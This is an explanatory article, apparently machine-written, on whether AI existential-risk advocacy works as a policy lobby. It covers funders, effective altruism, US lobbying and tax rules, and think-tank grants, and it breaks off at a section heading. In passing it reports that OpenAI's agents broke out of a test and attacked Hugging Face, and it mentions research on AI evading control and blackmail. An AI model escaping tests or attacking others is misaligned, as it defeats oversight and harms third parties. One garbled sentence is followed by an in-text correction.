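# AI existential-risk concern as a policy lobby, and how to tell advocacy from independent expert judgement

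## AI existential-risk concern and the charge that it is a lobby

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Some researchers, company founders, donors and campaigners believe that advanced AI poses such a risk. They argue that several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work, and that nobody has a dependable method for making such systems pursue the aims their makers intended. If a system became more capable than its overseers and pursued other aims, they argue, it could take control from them, perhaps permanently. Other specialists find one or more of these claims speculative, or think the danger is too remote to legislate for.

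X-risk advocates are people who accept the argument that AI poses an existential risk and want governments to act on it. The label excludes the many others who want AI regulated because of concerns about jobs, privacy or discrimination. Over about a decade, x-risk advocates have funded research centres, helped to place staff in government offices, hired lobbyists and, in 2026, spent heavily on US elections. Their opponents call them a lobby that presents its wishes as expertise.

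### Who the advocates are

Some of the people who warn of existential risk from AI are academics, such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Others work or have worked at AI companies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and publicly warns about where such models may lead. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later started Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. The largest donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is another donor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), campaigners include the British nonprofit ControlAI, which sponsors YouTube videos about the danger, and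 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has funded 30 media projects.

Many of these people came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traced it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began asking people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. It is hard to say who belongs to the movement, and critics often use "EA" and "the AI safety lobby" interchangeably. Amodei has said that he does not belong to it, but Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that a memo circulated in the White House in September 2026 put him at its foundation.

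### From research institutes to elections

The worry dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines more intelligent than their makers and whether people could control them. Institutions formed around it in the 2010s. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, singled out a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which led to a research agenda and an open letter supporting safe and beneficial AI that more than 8,000 people signed. OpenAI started as a nonprofit that December. New university centres followed in 2016, and in January 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

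Large grants came next. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Georgetown University $55 million for a technology think tank that opened in 2019. For most of the decade the donors aimed to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and The Philadelphia Inquirer put their spending on this effort at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Concern about existential risk from AI reached governments in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and in May a second group, including company chiefs, signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI. By September the US Senate was holding closed forums on AI with executives and researchers, and two senators had proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence. Britain held an international summit on AI safety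 in November.

Between 2023 and 2025 several advocacy groups registered to lobby Congress, moving from asking for attention to asking for particular bills. In 2026 advocates turned to voters. Public First, a political funding network whose donors include Amodei and other safety advocates, said it spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future, a rival network that is funded by technology investors and favors light federal rules, spent at least $54 million.

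### The charge

Researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems were among the first to object. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, covered their objections at length. Deborah Raji of Berkeley told its reporters that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a co-author of the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, added that Congress gives a technology its attention about once and then moves on, so whoever sets the topic uses up the chance. Both also feared that licensing, a remedy popular with advocates concerned about existential risk, would protect the companies rich enough to obtain a licence. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models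 burden exactly those companies and spare small ones. Neither side offered measurements. The diversion argument depends on whether attention is that scarce. A spokesman for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that takes Open Philanthropy money, thought analysts could discuss both kinds of harm at once.

The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) makes a related complaint from the political left. It describes EA as a coalition with financial, media and lobbying capacity whose moral calculations give the very rich an excuse for getting richer.

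Technology investors and officials in the Trump administration fear too much regulation, whereas Raji fears too little of the useful kind. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI and crypto czar, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The super PACs on his side (political committees that may raise and spend without limit) say that the complex's proposals would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that by September 2026 the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in an online campaign for AI.

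The fullest statement of this view is *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), an investigation by The Stanford Review, a student newspaper with a partisan bent. It alleges a premeditated effort to exploit the events of that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The investigation traces ties among the nonprofits that helped organise an open letter from employees of AI laboratories, including shared funders, past jobs, an account on an effective altruism (EA) forum and a talk at an EA conference in 2016. The shared funders are a real connection and worth knowing about, but a ten-year-old conference talk shows only that people moved in the same circles, not that they planned a campaign together.

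People who watch over government ethics have a narrower complaint, and to my mind-free reading of the record the sturdiest one.

*Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "People who watch over government ethics have a narrower complaint, and a sturdier one."*

Open Philanthropy had paid for AI fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said there appeared to be an attempt to mask the ties and asked for full disclosure. Fortune (2023) described the influence as wielded "covertly", which slightly overstates the secrecy,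 since the reporters took much of their material from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own web pages. But a voter who met a senator's aide could hardly have guessed that Open Philanthropy funded the aide through a nonprofit, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million.

### The reply

Defenders point out that in 2023 few people in Congress and the agencies understood AI. Politico found that supporters and critics agreed on this. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon as an attempt to fill that gap with technically trained public servants. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that offices without such staff risk being at the mercy of corporate lobbyists, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

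Defenders also say that the concern is sincere and came before the money. The dates mostly support them. Good wrote half a century before the large grants, and the Puerto Rico conference preceded the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz has promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), the blogger thezvi argues against the idea that the warnings are marketing, saying that companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction and that worried employees keep resigning so they can speak.

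Even when advocates are sincere, donors can choose which of them get a salary and a platform. Sincere people also exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it drew 10 million views. He had found a basis for "murder" deep in an Anthropic research paper, but he chose the word for its effect.

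The remaining defence is that the industry does the same things with more money. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, helped pay AI staffers in Congress through a science nonprofit. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used "lobby" to mean the industry's super PACs. But on the midterm figures above, the safety network outspent its main rival. Anthropic supplied part of that money, so its contribution counts as both industry spending and x-risk spending, and the field is no longer a simple contest between concerned citizens and business.

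### Four questions in one quarrel

Much of the dispute goes in circles because people answer one question with evidence about another. It contains at least four:

- Does an x-risk lobby exist?
- Did it change what governments did?
- Do the experts who speak for it judge independently, so that different evidence would have led them to a different conclusion, whoever paid?
- Is its influence undue, meaning that it rests on means, or exceeds any reasons, that a fair policy process would accept?

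A case from April 2023 shows that advocacy, influence, independence and impropriety are separate questions. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist with ties to EA, drew up a plan for licensing advanced AI and wrote in an email that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. This was an attempt to win officials over to a specific law, whether or not it legally counts as lobbying. But Congress passed no licensing law in the next three years, so the attempt alone is not evidence of an effect. The email also does not show whether Alstott would have reached a different view on different evidence. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI risk that same month, and its spokesman said that funders have no say over its analysis. Whether the approach was improper depends on other facts, such as Alstott's request that recipients keep the document off the public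 internet, which RAND explained by saying that the draft was not final.

### Experts who want something

People can be both experts and advocates, though critics often assume they must be one or the other. Political scientists have had a name for groups of such people since at least 1992, when the international-relations scholar Peter Haas set out the idea of an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge needed for policy. Its members share principles that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a common policy project.

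Expert communities gain influence when officials face a problem they do not understand. Officials turn to specialists to explain the problem and the likely results of each course of action, and those specialists also shape what the officials see as their own interests. If members of the community take government posts, their influence can outlast the crisis that brought them in. The presence of like-minded experts in government is therefore as consistent with Haas's model as it is with a lobby.

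Haas separated epistemic communities from their neighbours by what members have in common:

| | Shared beliefs about causes | No shared beliefs about causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principles** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principles** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

He also proposed a test. If findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. His example was whaling, a debate that involved whale biologists, whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. On this test, good evidence about whale stocks should be able to change the biologists' position even when it changes nobody else's. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that experts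 lose influence over the officials they advise if their goals turn out to come from something other than their expertise. She distinguished epistemic communities from lobbying groups, which work from a fixed agenda.

Two problems make the test harder to use than it looks. Haas himself observed that ties within a community give moral support to people with unpopular beliefs and discourage them from recanting later. The community also sets its own standards of validity, so agreement among its members does not necessarily mean that everyone with relevant knowledge agrees. Both problems are acute for x-risk advocates, who share funders and friendships and whose central claim is about systems that do not yet exist.

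Belfield applied the concept to AI in 2020 and concluded that the "AI community" qualified. Its members had recognised expertise, shared causal beliefs and common projects, and they had helped to put autonomous weapons on the international agenda. He explained their success using five conditions from Cross: the issue was uncertain and prominent, they had access to decision-makers, their data were respected, they entered the debate early, and their coalition was more cohesive than its competitors. He expected them to have less opportunity for influence as the subject became more political, which it since has.

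Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was writing partly about his own colleagues. A bigger problem with applying his conclusion to x-risk advocates is that he was describing a much wider community. It included campaigners against autonomous weapons, Google employees protesting against military contracts, and groups that study algorithmic discrimination. The respected data he had in mind concerned bias and the error rates of existing systems, the kind of evidence Raji and Venkatasubramanian rely on. They belong to his AI community as much as the signatories of the extinction warning do, and by 2023 the two camps were giving Washington different advice about what to regulate first.

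## How the law separates research, advocacy, lobbying and campaigning

American law defines lobbying in two ways, so whether an x-risk lobby exists can depend on which definition is used. The Lobbying Disclosure Act determines who must appear on a public register. Tax law determines how much lobbying a charity can do before it owes tax or loses its exemption. Election law adds separate rules for spending on candidates. An organisation can be lobbying under one definition but not the other, so "they are not registered lobbyists" can be accurate about a group that may still be lobbying under tax law.

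### Who has to register

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995 so that the public could see who pays people to influence federal decisions. The Act's central term is "lobbying contact", which means any spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official, on behalf of a client, about such matters as federal legislation, regulations, government policy, contracts or Senate-confirmed appointments. An organisation whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client.

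Every member of Congress and every congressional employee is a covered official. In the executive branch, the term includes the president, White House staff, agency heads, other political appointees, and generals and admirals. It excludes most career civil servants, so a nonprofit could spend a month persuading an agency's permanent technical staff without making a lobbying contact.

Congress also exempted many kinds of communication from the definition of a lobbying contact, including published articles, broadcasts, testimony to a congressional committee, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and written comments in a public proceeding. An expert can therefore testify that Congress should license AI developers without making a lobbying contact, but she makes one if she argues the same case privately to a senator's aide on her employer's behalf.

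Even then, the Act counts her as a lobbyist only if she is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. Those activities include research and preparation that she intended, when she did the work, for use in lobbying contacts. Once her employer has a lobbyist, it must register within 45 days unless the sums involved are small. Since January 2025, the exemption has covered organisations that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and lobbying firms that earn no more than $3,500 a quarter from the client in question.

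It is easy to stay under the 20 percent threshold without trying. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, who keep the register, gives the example of two lawyers at a firm. One spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and meets officials. The other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays. A think tank could easily divide its work the same way, with a director who occasionally sees senators and a researcher who writes the briefing papers.

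The register is also a poor guide to who funds an organisation's lobbying. A registrant must name any outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to its lobbying and actively takes part in planning or supervising it. Under the guidance, donating alone does not count as active participation. A grant-maker such as Coefficient Giving could therefore fund much of a group's work without being named, provided it left the lobbying decisions to the group.

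The Act does not cover appeals to the public. If a campaign persuades ten thousand people to call the Senate about a bill, the cost of persuading them does not count towards registration.

### What counts as lobbying for a charity

About thirty types of organisation can qualify for tax exemption under section 501(c) of the tax code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under I.R.C. Section 501(c)* (2024), and two of them matter here. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, which may lobby within limits but may not campaign for or against candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, which the Congressional Research Service says may lobby without limit and may also campaign, as long as campaigning and other activity outside its exempt purpose are not its main activity. Private foundations, a class of charity that includes many grant-makers, are under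 a stricter rule than other charities, because any money they spend on lobbying is taxable under the Code of Federal Regulations.

The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines lobbying for charities that choose to have theirs measured in dollars. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's employee or another official involved in writing legislation that refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. A specific proposal that the charity supports or opposes counts as legislation, even if no bill exists yet.

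Grass-roots lobbying is an appeal to the public. It too must refer to specific legislation and take a view on it, but it must also encourage people to act. A charity encourages action if it asks readers to contact a legislator, gives them the legislator's address, supplies a petition, or names the legislators who oppose the bill or are undecided.

Much advocacy therefore does not count as lobbying. A newsletter can praise a bill and urge its passage without lobbying, if it does not encourage readers to act. One of the Treasury's examples is a coupon for readers to send to their legislators with the words "I support a drug-free America." This is not lobbying, because the phrase is not widely identified with any particular bill. By the same reasoning, a charity could collect signatures for "safe AI" without spending any of its lobbying allowance.

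The Treasury closed part of this gap for paid advertising. If a charity advertises in the mass media within two weeks of a vote on a highly publicised bill, tax officials may presume that the advertisement is grass-roots lobbying even if it doesn't urge anyone to act. But the regulation defines mass media as television, radio, billboards, and general newspapers and magazines, which leaves out online video, the medium in which ControlAI and Drew Spartz work.

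The tax definition and the Disclosure Act disagree about several ordinary activities:

| Activity | Lobbying Disclosure Act | Tax rules for charities |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a senator's aide to support a pending bill | Lobbying contact | Direct lobbying |
| Testifying against a bill without an invitation | Exempt | Direct lobbying |
| Privately sending a political appointee draft text for a regulation | Lobbying contact | Not lobbying |
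| Paying for a video that asks viewers to call their senators about a named bill | Outside the Act | Grass-roots lobbying |
| Briefing a member of Congress on AI risk without mentioning a bill or proposal | Depends on whether the briefing turns to what government should do | Not lobbying |

The third row matters a good deal for AI policy because agencies make much of that policy. In the Treasury's example, a legislature requires day-care providers to be licensed, and a week later an organisation sends an agency detailed proposed rules for the licences. Tax law does not count this as lobbying, because its definition of "legislation" excludes the actions of executive bodies. It would treat an AI charity that drafted an agency's rules for licensing developers the same way.

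Charities that use the dollar test are allowed to apply the tax definitions when they report their federal lobbying costs, and their totals then include grass-roots and state lobbying. Organisations that report under the Disclosure Act's own definitions leave both out. Two groups' published totals may therefore differ partly because the groups counted different things.

### How much a charity may spend

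A charity that opts in under section 501(h) may spend a share of its budget on lobbying, and the share falls as the budget grows. The budget here means what the charity spends on its exempt purposes, excluding some fundraising costs. The U.S. Code sets the limit at 20 percent of the first $500,000, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million.

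For a charity with a budget of $3 million, that gives:

$$100{,}000 + 75{,}000 + 50{,}000 + 75{,}000 = 300{,}000$$

The charity may spend up to $300,000 a year on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter, $75,000, may go on appeals to the public. The two limits apply separately, so if the charity spent only $280,000 on lobbying in total but $95,000 of that on public appeals, it would exceed the smaller limit by $20,000 and owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $5,000.

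That penalty is mild, but according to the IRS, a charity loses its exemption if its average spending over four years is more than 150 percent of either limit. For this charity, that would mean averaging more than $450,000 a year in total or more than $112,500 a year on public appeals.

The formula caps a charity's lobbying spending at $1 million, a limit that applies to budgets above $17 million, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity with a $3 million budget can spend a tenth of it on lobbying, while one with a $50 million budget can spend only a fiftieth. A large charity that wants to lobby more therefore has a reason to set up an affiliated 501(c)(4).

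The limit applies to spending, so it is a poor measure of effort. The Treasury's regulation excludes volunteers' unpaid time, but counts what a charity spends on recruiting and training them to collect signatures for a bill. A movement with many committed volunteers can therefore do a lot of lobbying with very little lobbying expenditure.

### When a paper about a bill counts as research

Under the Treasury's exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research," a think tank can publish a study that says Congress should pass a particular bill, send the study to every senator and count none of the cost as lobbying. The study may advocate a position if it contains a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion. "Nonpartisan" in this rule has nothing to do with political parties, and a paper can qualify without being neutral.

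The regulation illustrates the rule with a series of examples about pesticides. In one, a consultant writes a "fact sheet" that supports several pending bills to curtail pesticide use. It reports the experiments that support its conclusions and omits those that contradict them, so it falls outside the exception. In another, an organisation publishes a study that finds a pesticide extremely harmful and calls a pending ban "appropriate and much needed". The study also covers the pesticide's advantages, and it counts as research even though it names the undecided senators on the relevant committee. If it ended by telling readers to write to those senators, it would be lobbying.

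An organisation cannot distribute a study only to people interested in only one side of the issue. It also cannot broadcast a programme in favour of a ban at eight on a Thursday evening and the opposing programme at seven on a Sunday morning.

Another rule keeps charities from disguising lobbying as research. Suppose a charity spends $5,000 on a balanced report about a bill, leaves copies in its office, and then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to contact their legislators. The report becomes grass-roots lobbying, and the charity must count what it paid for the report in the six months before the mailing as lobbying spending. But if the charity first sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in its newsletter, on the scale usual for such reports, only the cost of the mailing and the letter counts.

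Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy, calls the exception "a great way for nonprofits to maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses" in *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*. Both the advice and the exception are legitimate, but a nonprofit may label its work as research partly for accounting reasons.

The exception only partly identifies independent expert judgement. It excludes the crudest advocacy, the kind that hides contrary evidence, and requiring an organisation to set out the other side's facts gives critics something to check. But "independent" in the test mostly refers to the opinion that readers must be able to form. The examples barely address whether the author would have reached another conclusion if the evidence had been different.

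In one of the regulation's examples, a funder pays a university professor to write a book on pesticides and crop yields. The funder takes no position and does not control what he writes. The book argues against pending pesticide bans and qualifies as research. In the example, the funder is satisfied that the professor is exceptionally well qualified, but there is no explanation of why it chose him over an equally qualified colleague with the opposite view. A donor who picks researchers for conclusions they already hold can fund a series of full and fair studies that all reach the same conclusion. Critics suspect roughly this of the large AI-risk grants.

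The test can also exclude statements that reflect independent expert judgement. The one-sentence extinction warning of 2023 would not count as research under the regulation, which excludes unsupported opinion, whether or not the signatories had examined the evidence for themselves. It would not count as lobbying either, because it mentioned no legislation.

### The licensing plan of April 2023

The licensing plan that Jeff Alstott shared with congressional staffers shows how hard these rules can be to apply. Under the Disclosure Act, congressional staffers are covered officials and a legislative proposal is a covered subject. If Alstott was acting for RAND, his approaches look like lobbying contacts, unless one of the exemptions applies. The exemption for published material would not, because he had asked recipients to keep the document off the public internet. But sending one document to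 40 people does not take long, and he was not a lobbyist under the Act unless he also spent a fifth of his working time on lobbying over three months.

Under the tax rules for charities, the main question would instead be whether the document qualified as research, because a specific licensing proposal counts as legislation even if nobody has introduced it. Keeping the document off the internet would not necessarily disqualify it, since an organisation may share research with officials alone. Sending it to both parties would help it qualify. The deciding factor would be whether it set out the case against licensing fairly enough for a staffer to disagree with its conclusion.

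### Campaigning for candidates

The rules change again when an organisation tries to influence an election. Charities may not do so at all, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). A 501(c)(4) organisation may campaign, and the IRS has held that it keeps its exemption as long as it is primarily engaged in promoting social welfare. How to measure "primarily" has long been disputed.

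Super PACs exist to influence elections. They emerged after two court cases in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Their budgets are unlimited, but they may not give money to federal candidates and must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

A 501(c)(4) can set up a super PAC. In July 2010 the FEC allowed the Club for Growth, a 501(c)(4), to set one up and pay for the PAC's administration and fundraising, as the law firm Wiley Rein reported in *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs* (2010). This arrangement can hide the original source of the money, because if a company gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the 501(c)(4) as the donor. The 501(c)(4) must also report its own independent spending on a federal election to the FEC if it exceeds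 $250, so the public can often see what the group spent without seeing who funded it.

Public First Action is the 501(c)(4) in the Public First network. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, it advocates AI safety and transparency, does not have to disclose its donors under election law, and has ties to three super PACs. One backs Democrats, one concentrates on Republicans and one is bipartisan. Anthropic was its only publicly known donor when Axios reported on the network in spring 2026.

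The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. It treats Anthropic and OpenAI as companies buying influence for the AI industry. Axios presents the group Anthropic funds as the safety side of a fight with the industry's super PACs. Both descriptions fit the legal facts, because no rule distinguishes an AI company paying for stricter regulation from one paying for its own advantage.

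### Eight organisations under these rules

The table sets eight organisations beside the rule that matters most for each. Several of them do more than one kind of work.

| Organisation | Kind of body | Main work described | Rule that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Think tank | Policy research, including on AI risk | A study may back a bill and still count as research |
| CSET, at Georgetown University | University think tank | Research on technology policy | Published reports are not lobbying contacts |
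| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nonprofit | Pays for AI fellows in Congress and agencies | People working as congressional staff are officials whom others lobby |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Research nonprofit with a separate fund | Technical papers and computing grants; advocacy through the fund | A 501(c)(4)'s lobbying does not use up a charity's allowance |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit | Open letters and media projects | Appeals that mention no legislation are not lobbying for tax purposes |
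| ControlAI | British nonprofit | Public campaigning about AI risk | Britain's register covers only consultant lobbyists |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | Seeks support in Congress for AI safety laws | No limit on lobbying, but it must register above the thresholds |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs | Advocacy and elections | It may campaign if that is not its main activity |

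The last two organisations in the table make it hard to deny that an x-risk lobby exists in the ordinary sense of the word. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, says Americans for Responsible Innovation seeks bipartisan support for AI safety legislation, and gives a figure for its lobbying expenses. Public First Action raises money to elect candidates. People who reject the word "lobby" are usually thinking of the research bodies, while people who insist on it often don't distinguish the research bodies from the campaigners.

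By default, the law treats separate legal entities as separate actors. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act guidance, each one normally decides for itself whether it has to register. Two linked nonprofits that each spent $12,000 a quarter on lobbying would both be exempt, while a single nonprofit that spent $24,000 and employed a lobbyist would have to register. The tax code does count affiliated charities together, but only with other charities, and only if one has to follow the other's decisions on legislation or has enough representatives on the other's board to control those decisions. If a charity and a 501(c)(4) share a director, an office and a list of bills they want passed, the charity's lobbying limit doesn't change and the 501(c)(4) still has no limit.

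Nonprofits across the political spectrum use such pairs, which are lawful and often sensible because they keep tax-deductible gifts from funding unlimited lobbying. But when judging a source, the people behind an organisation may be a better guide than its name. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and one of the leaders of Public First Action. When he speaks for Americans for Responsible Innovation about what Congress should do, a listener would want to know about his other role, which neither organisation's tax status would reveal.

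Whether an organisation such as ControlAI must register as a lobbyist depends on the country. Britain's register is for consultants who lobby on behalf of paying clients, so an organisation whose own staff brief members of parliament does not have to join. ControlAI's absence from that register would therefore not be evidence that it does no lobbying. In Washington, the same work could require registration if a paid employee spent enough time on it.

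These legal categories do not measure accuracy. Innovation Council Action, a group backed by David Sacks that plans to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, is a 501(c)(4), as is Public First Action. The two want opposite things from Congress, and their shared tax status does not help a voter decide which describes the risks more accurately. A registered lobbyist may give a senator a more careful summary of the evidence than one published by a professor with no client.

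## Grants to think tanks and fellows placed in government

Before x-risk donors paid for lobbyists or election campaigns, they funded experts, both researchers at think tanks and fellows who spent a year or two in government offices on a nonprofit's payroll. Little of this work has to appear on a lobbying register, so readers need another way to judge it.

Listing what is on record is easier than working out what would have happened without the grants. The record covers how much each donor gave, which posts the money paid for, what the people in those posts worked on, and who chose them. But a large grant changes little if it pays for work that somebody else would have funded.

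Open Philanthropy published its reasoning for an early grant unrelated to AI. In 2014 Vermont passed a law that required a report on legalising marijuana but provided no money for it. State officials found $20,000, but Beau Kilmer, a researcher at RAND, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid the remaining $103,000. *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains that the law guaranteed a report of some kind, so the grant paid for the difference between RAND's report and one by cheaper researchers. Open Philanthropy also worried about concentrating its early grants within a small, close-knit community of researchers, and critics later made much the same complaint about its AI grants.

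### The think-tank grants

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, listed Open Philanthropy's main grants to Washington think tanks. The largest went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which launched with $55 million and received another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy's own record matches the $55 million figure, which it spread over five years. CSET was led by Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

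Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely", and other donors' records fit that description. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records $2 million for the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity. Hewlett gave another $3 million in 2022 and $275,000 in 2024, and the Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2023) records $250,000. These four grants total about $5.5 million, roughly 5 percent of the combined sum when Open Philanthropy's $97 million is included.

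CSET's spokeswoman, Tessa Baker, told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms of existing AI. Even if she was right, the funder made a large difference, because CSET did not exist before the $55 million and would probably have been much smaller, or never founded, without it.

RAND, by contrast, has advised the US government since the 1940s and would surely have studied AI without Open Philanthropy's money. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million that May for biosecurity. Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, could spend both gifts as he saw fit. The funder's records show a larger sum for biosecurity than Politico reported, and several later gifts, including the one in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology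 Initiatives* (2023).

| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund | Good Ventures |
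| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

These gifts total $46 million, of which $32 million was for purposes other than biosecurity. The May 2023 gift is $4 million larger than Politico's figure, perhaps because Open Philanthropy added to it later. RAND also has a second donor concerned with existential risk, Jaan Tallinn. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $1 million from him in 2025.

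Not all of the $32 million went to extinction research. Politico described the April 2023 gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", but that phrase is the name of the funder's grant programme. Matheny divided the gift between research and training. Some of the later money went to a graduate school and to research on China, on the recommendation of the funder's head of AI governance grants. Because part of the money trained people for policy jobs, looking only at RAND's papers would miss some of what it paid for.

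Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the gifts, which is consistent with RAND's assurance that funders have no say over its analysis. But Open Philanthropy gave him that discretion because it liked his work at the intelligence agency, at CSET and in the White House. A funder that chooses someone whose priorities it shares has little need to give instructions. Grant records cannot settle whether such money changes what researchers conclude.

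Politico's third example was a 2020 grant to the Center for a New American Security to fund the work of one researcher, Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI. Scharre had published a book on autonomous weapons two years before the grant, so he was already an established commentator on military AI. The centre's spokeswoman said it takes no institutional positions and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission.

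### The licensing proposal

Politico's most concrete example of a funded expert seeking a particular law was Jeff Alstott's licensing plan. Its reporters learned of the plan from an email Alstott sent on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. According to the email, about 40 congressional staffers had seen the plan. Alstott wanted licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He told the recipients that the document was "not a RAND report".

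That remark weakens RAND's defence a little. A think tank's safeguards apply mainly to what it publishes, and it is unclear how far they covered a private draft that a RAND employee was showing to congressional staff. But the April gift is unlikely to have led to the plan. Alstott had a detailed proposal by the middle of the month and had already taken it around Congress, so he had probably begun work on it before the money arrived.

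Alstott and his chief executive, Matheny, soon made their case publicly. In September Alstott testified about existential risk to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in *The Washington Post*. By then Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in their framework for AI legislation. Politico did not show that they got the idea from Alstott, and they could have found it elsewhere, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license AI developers.

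### The fellows in 2023

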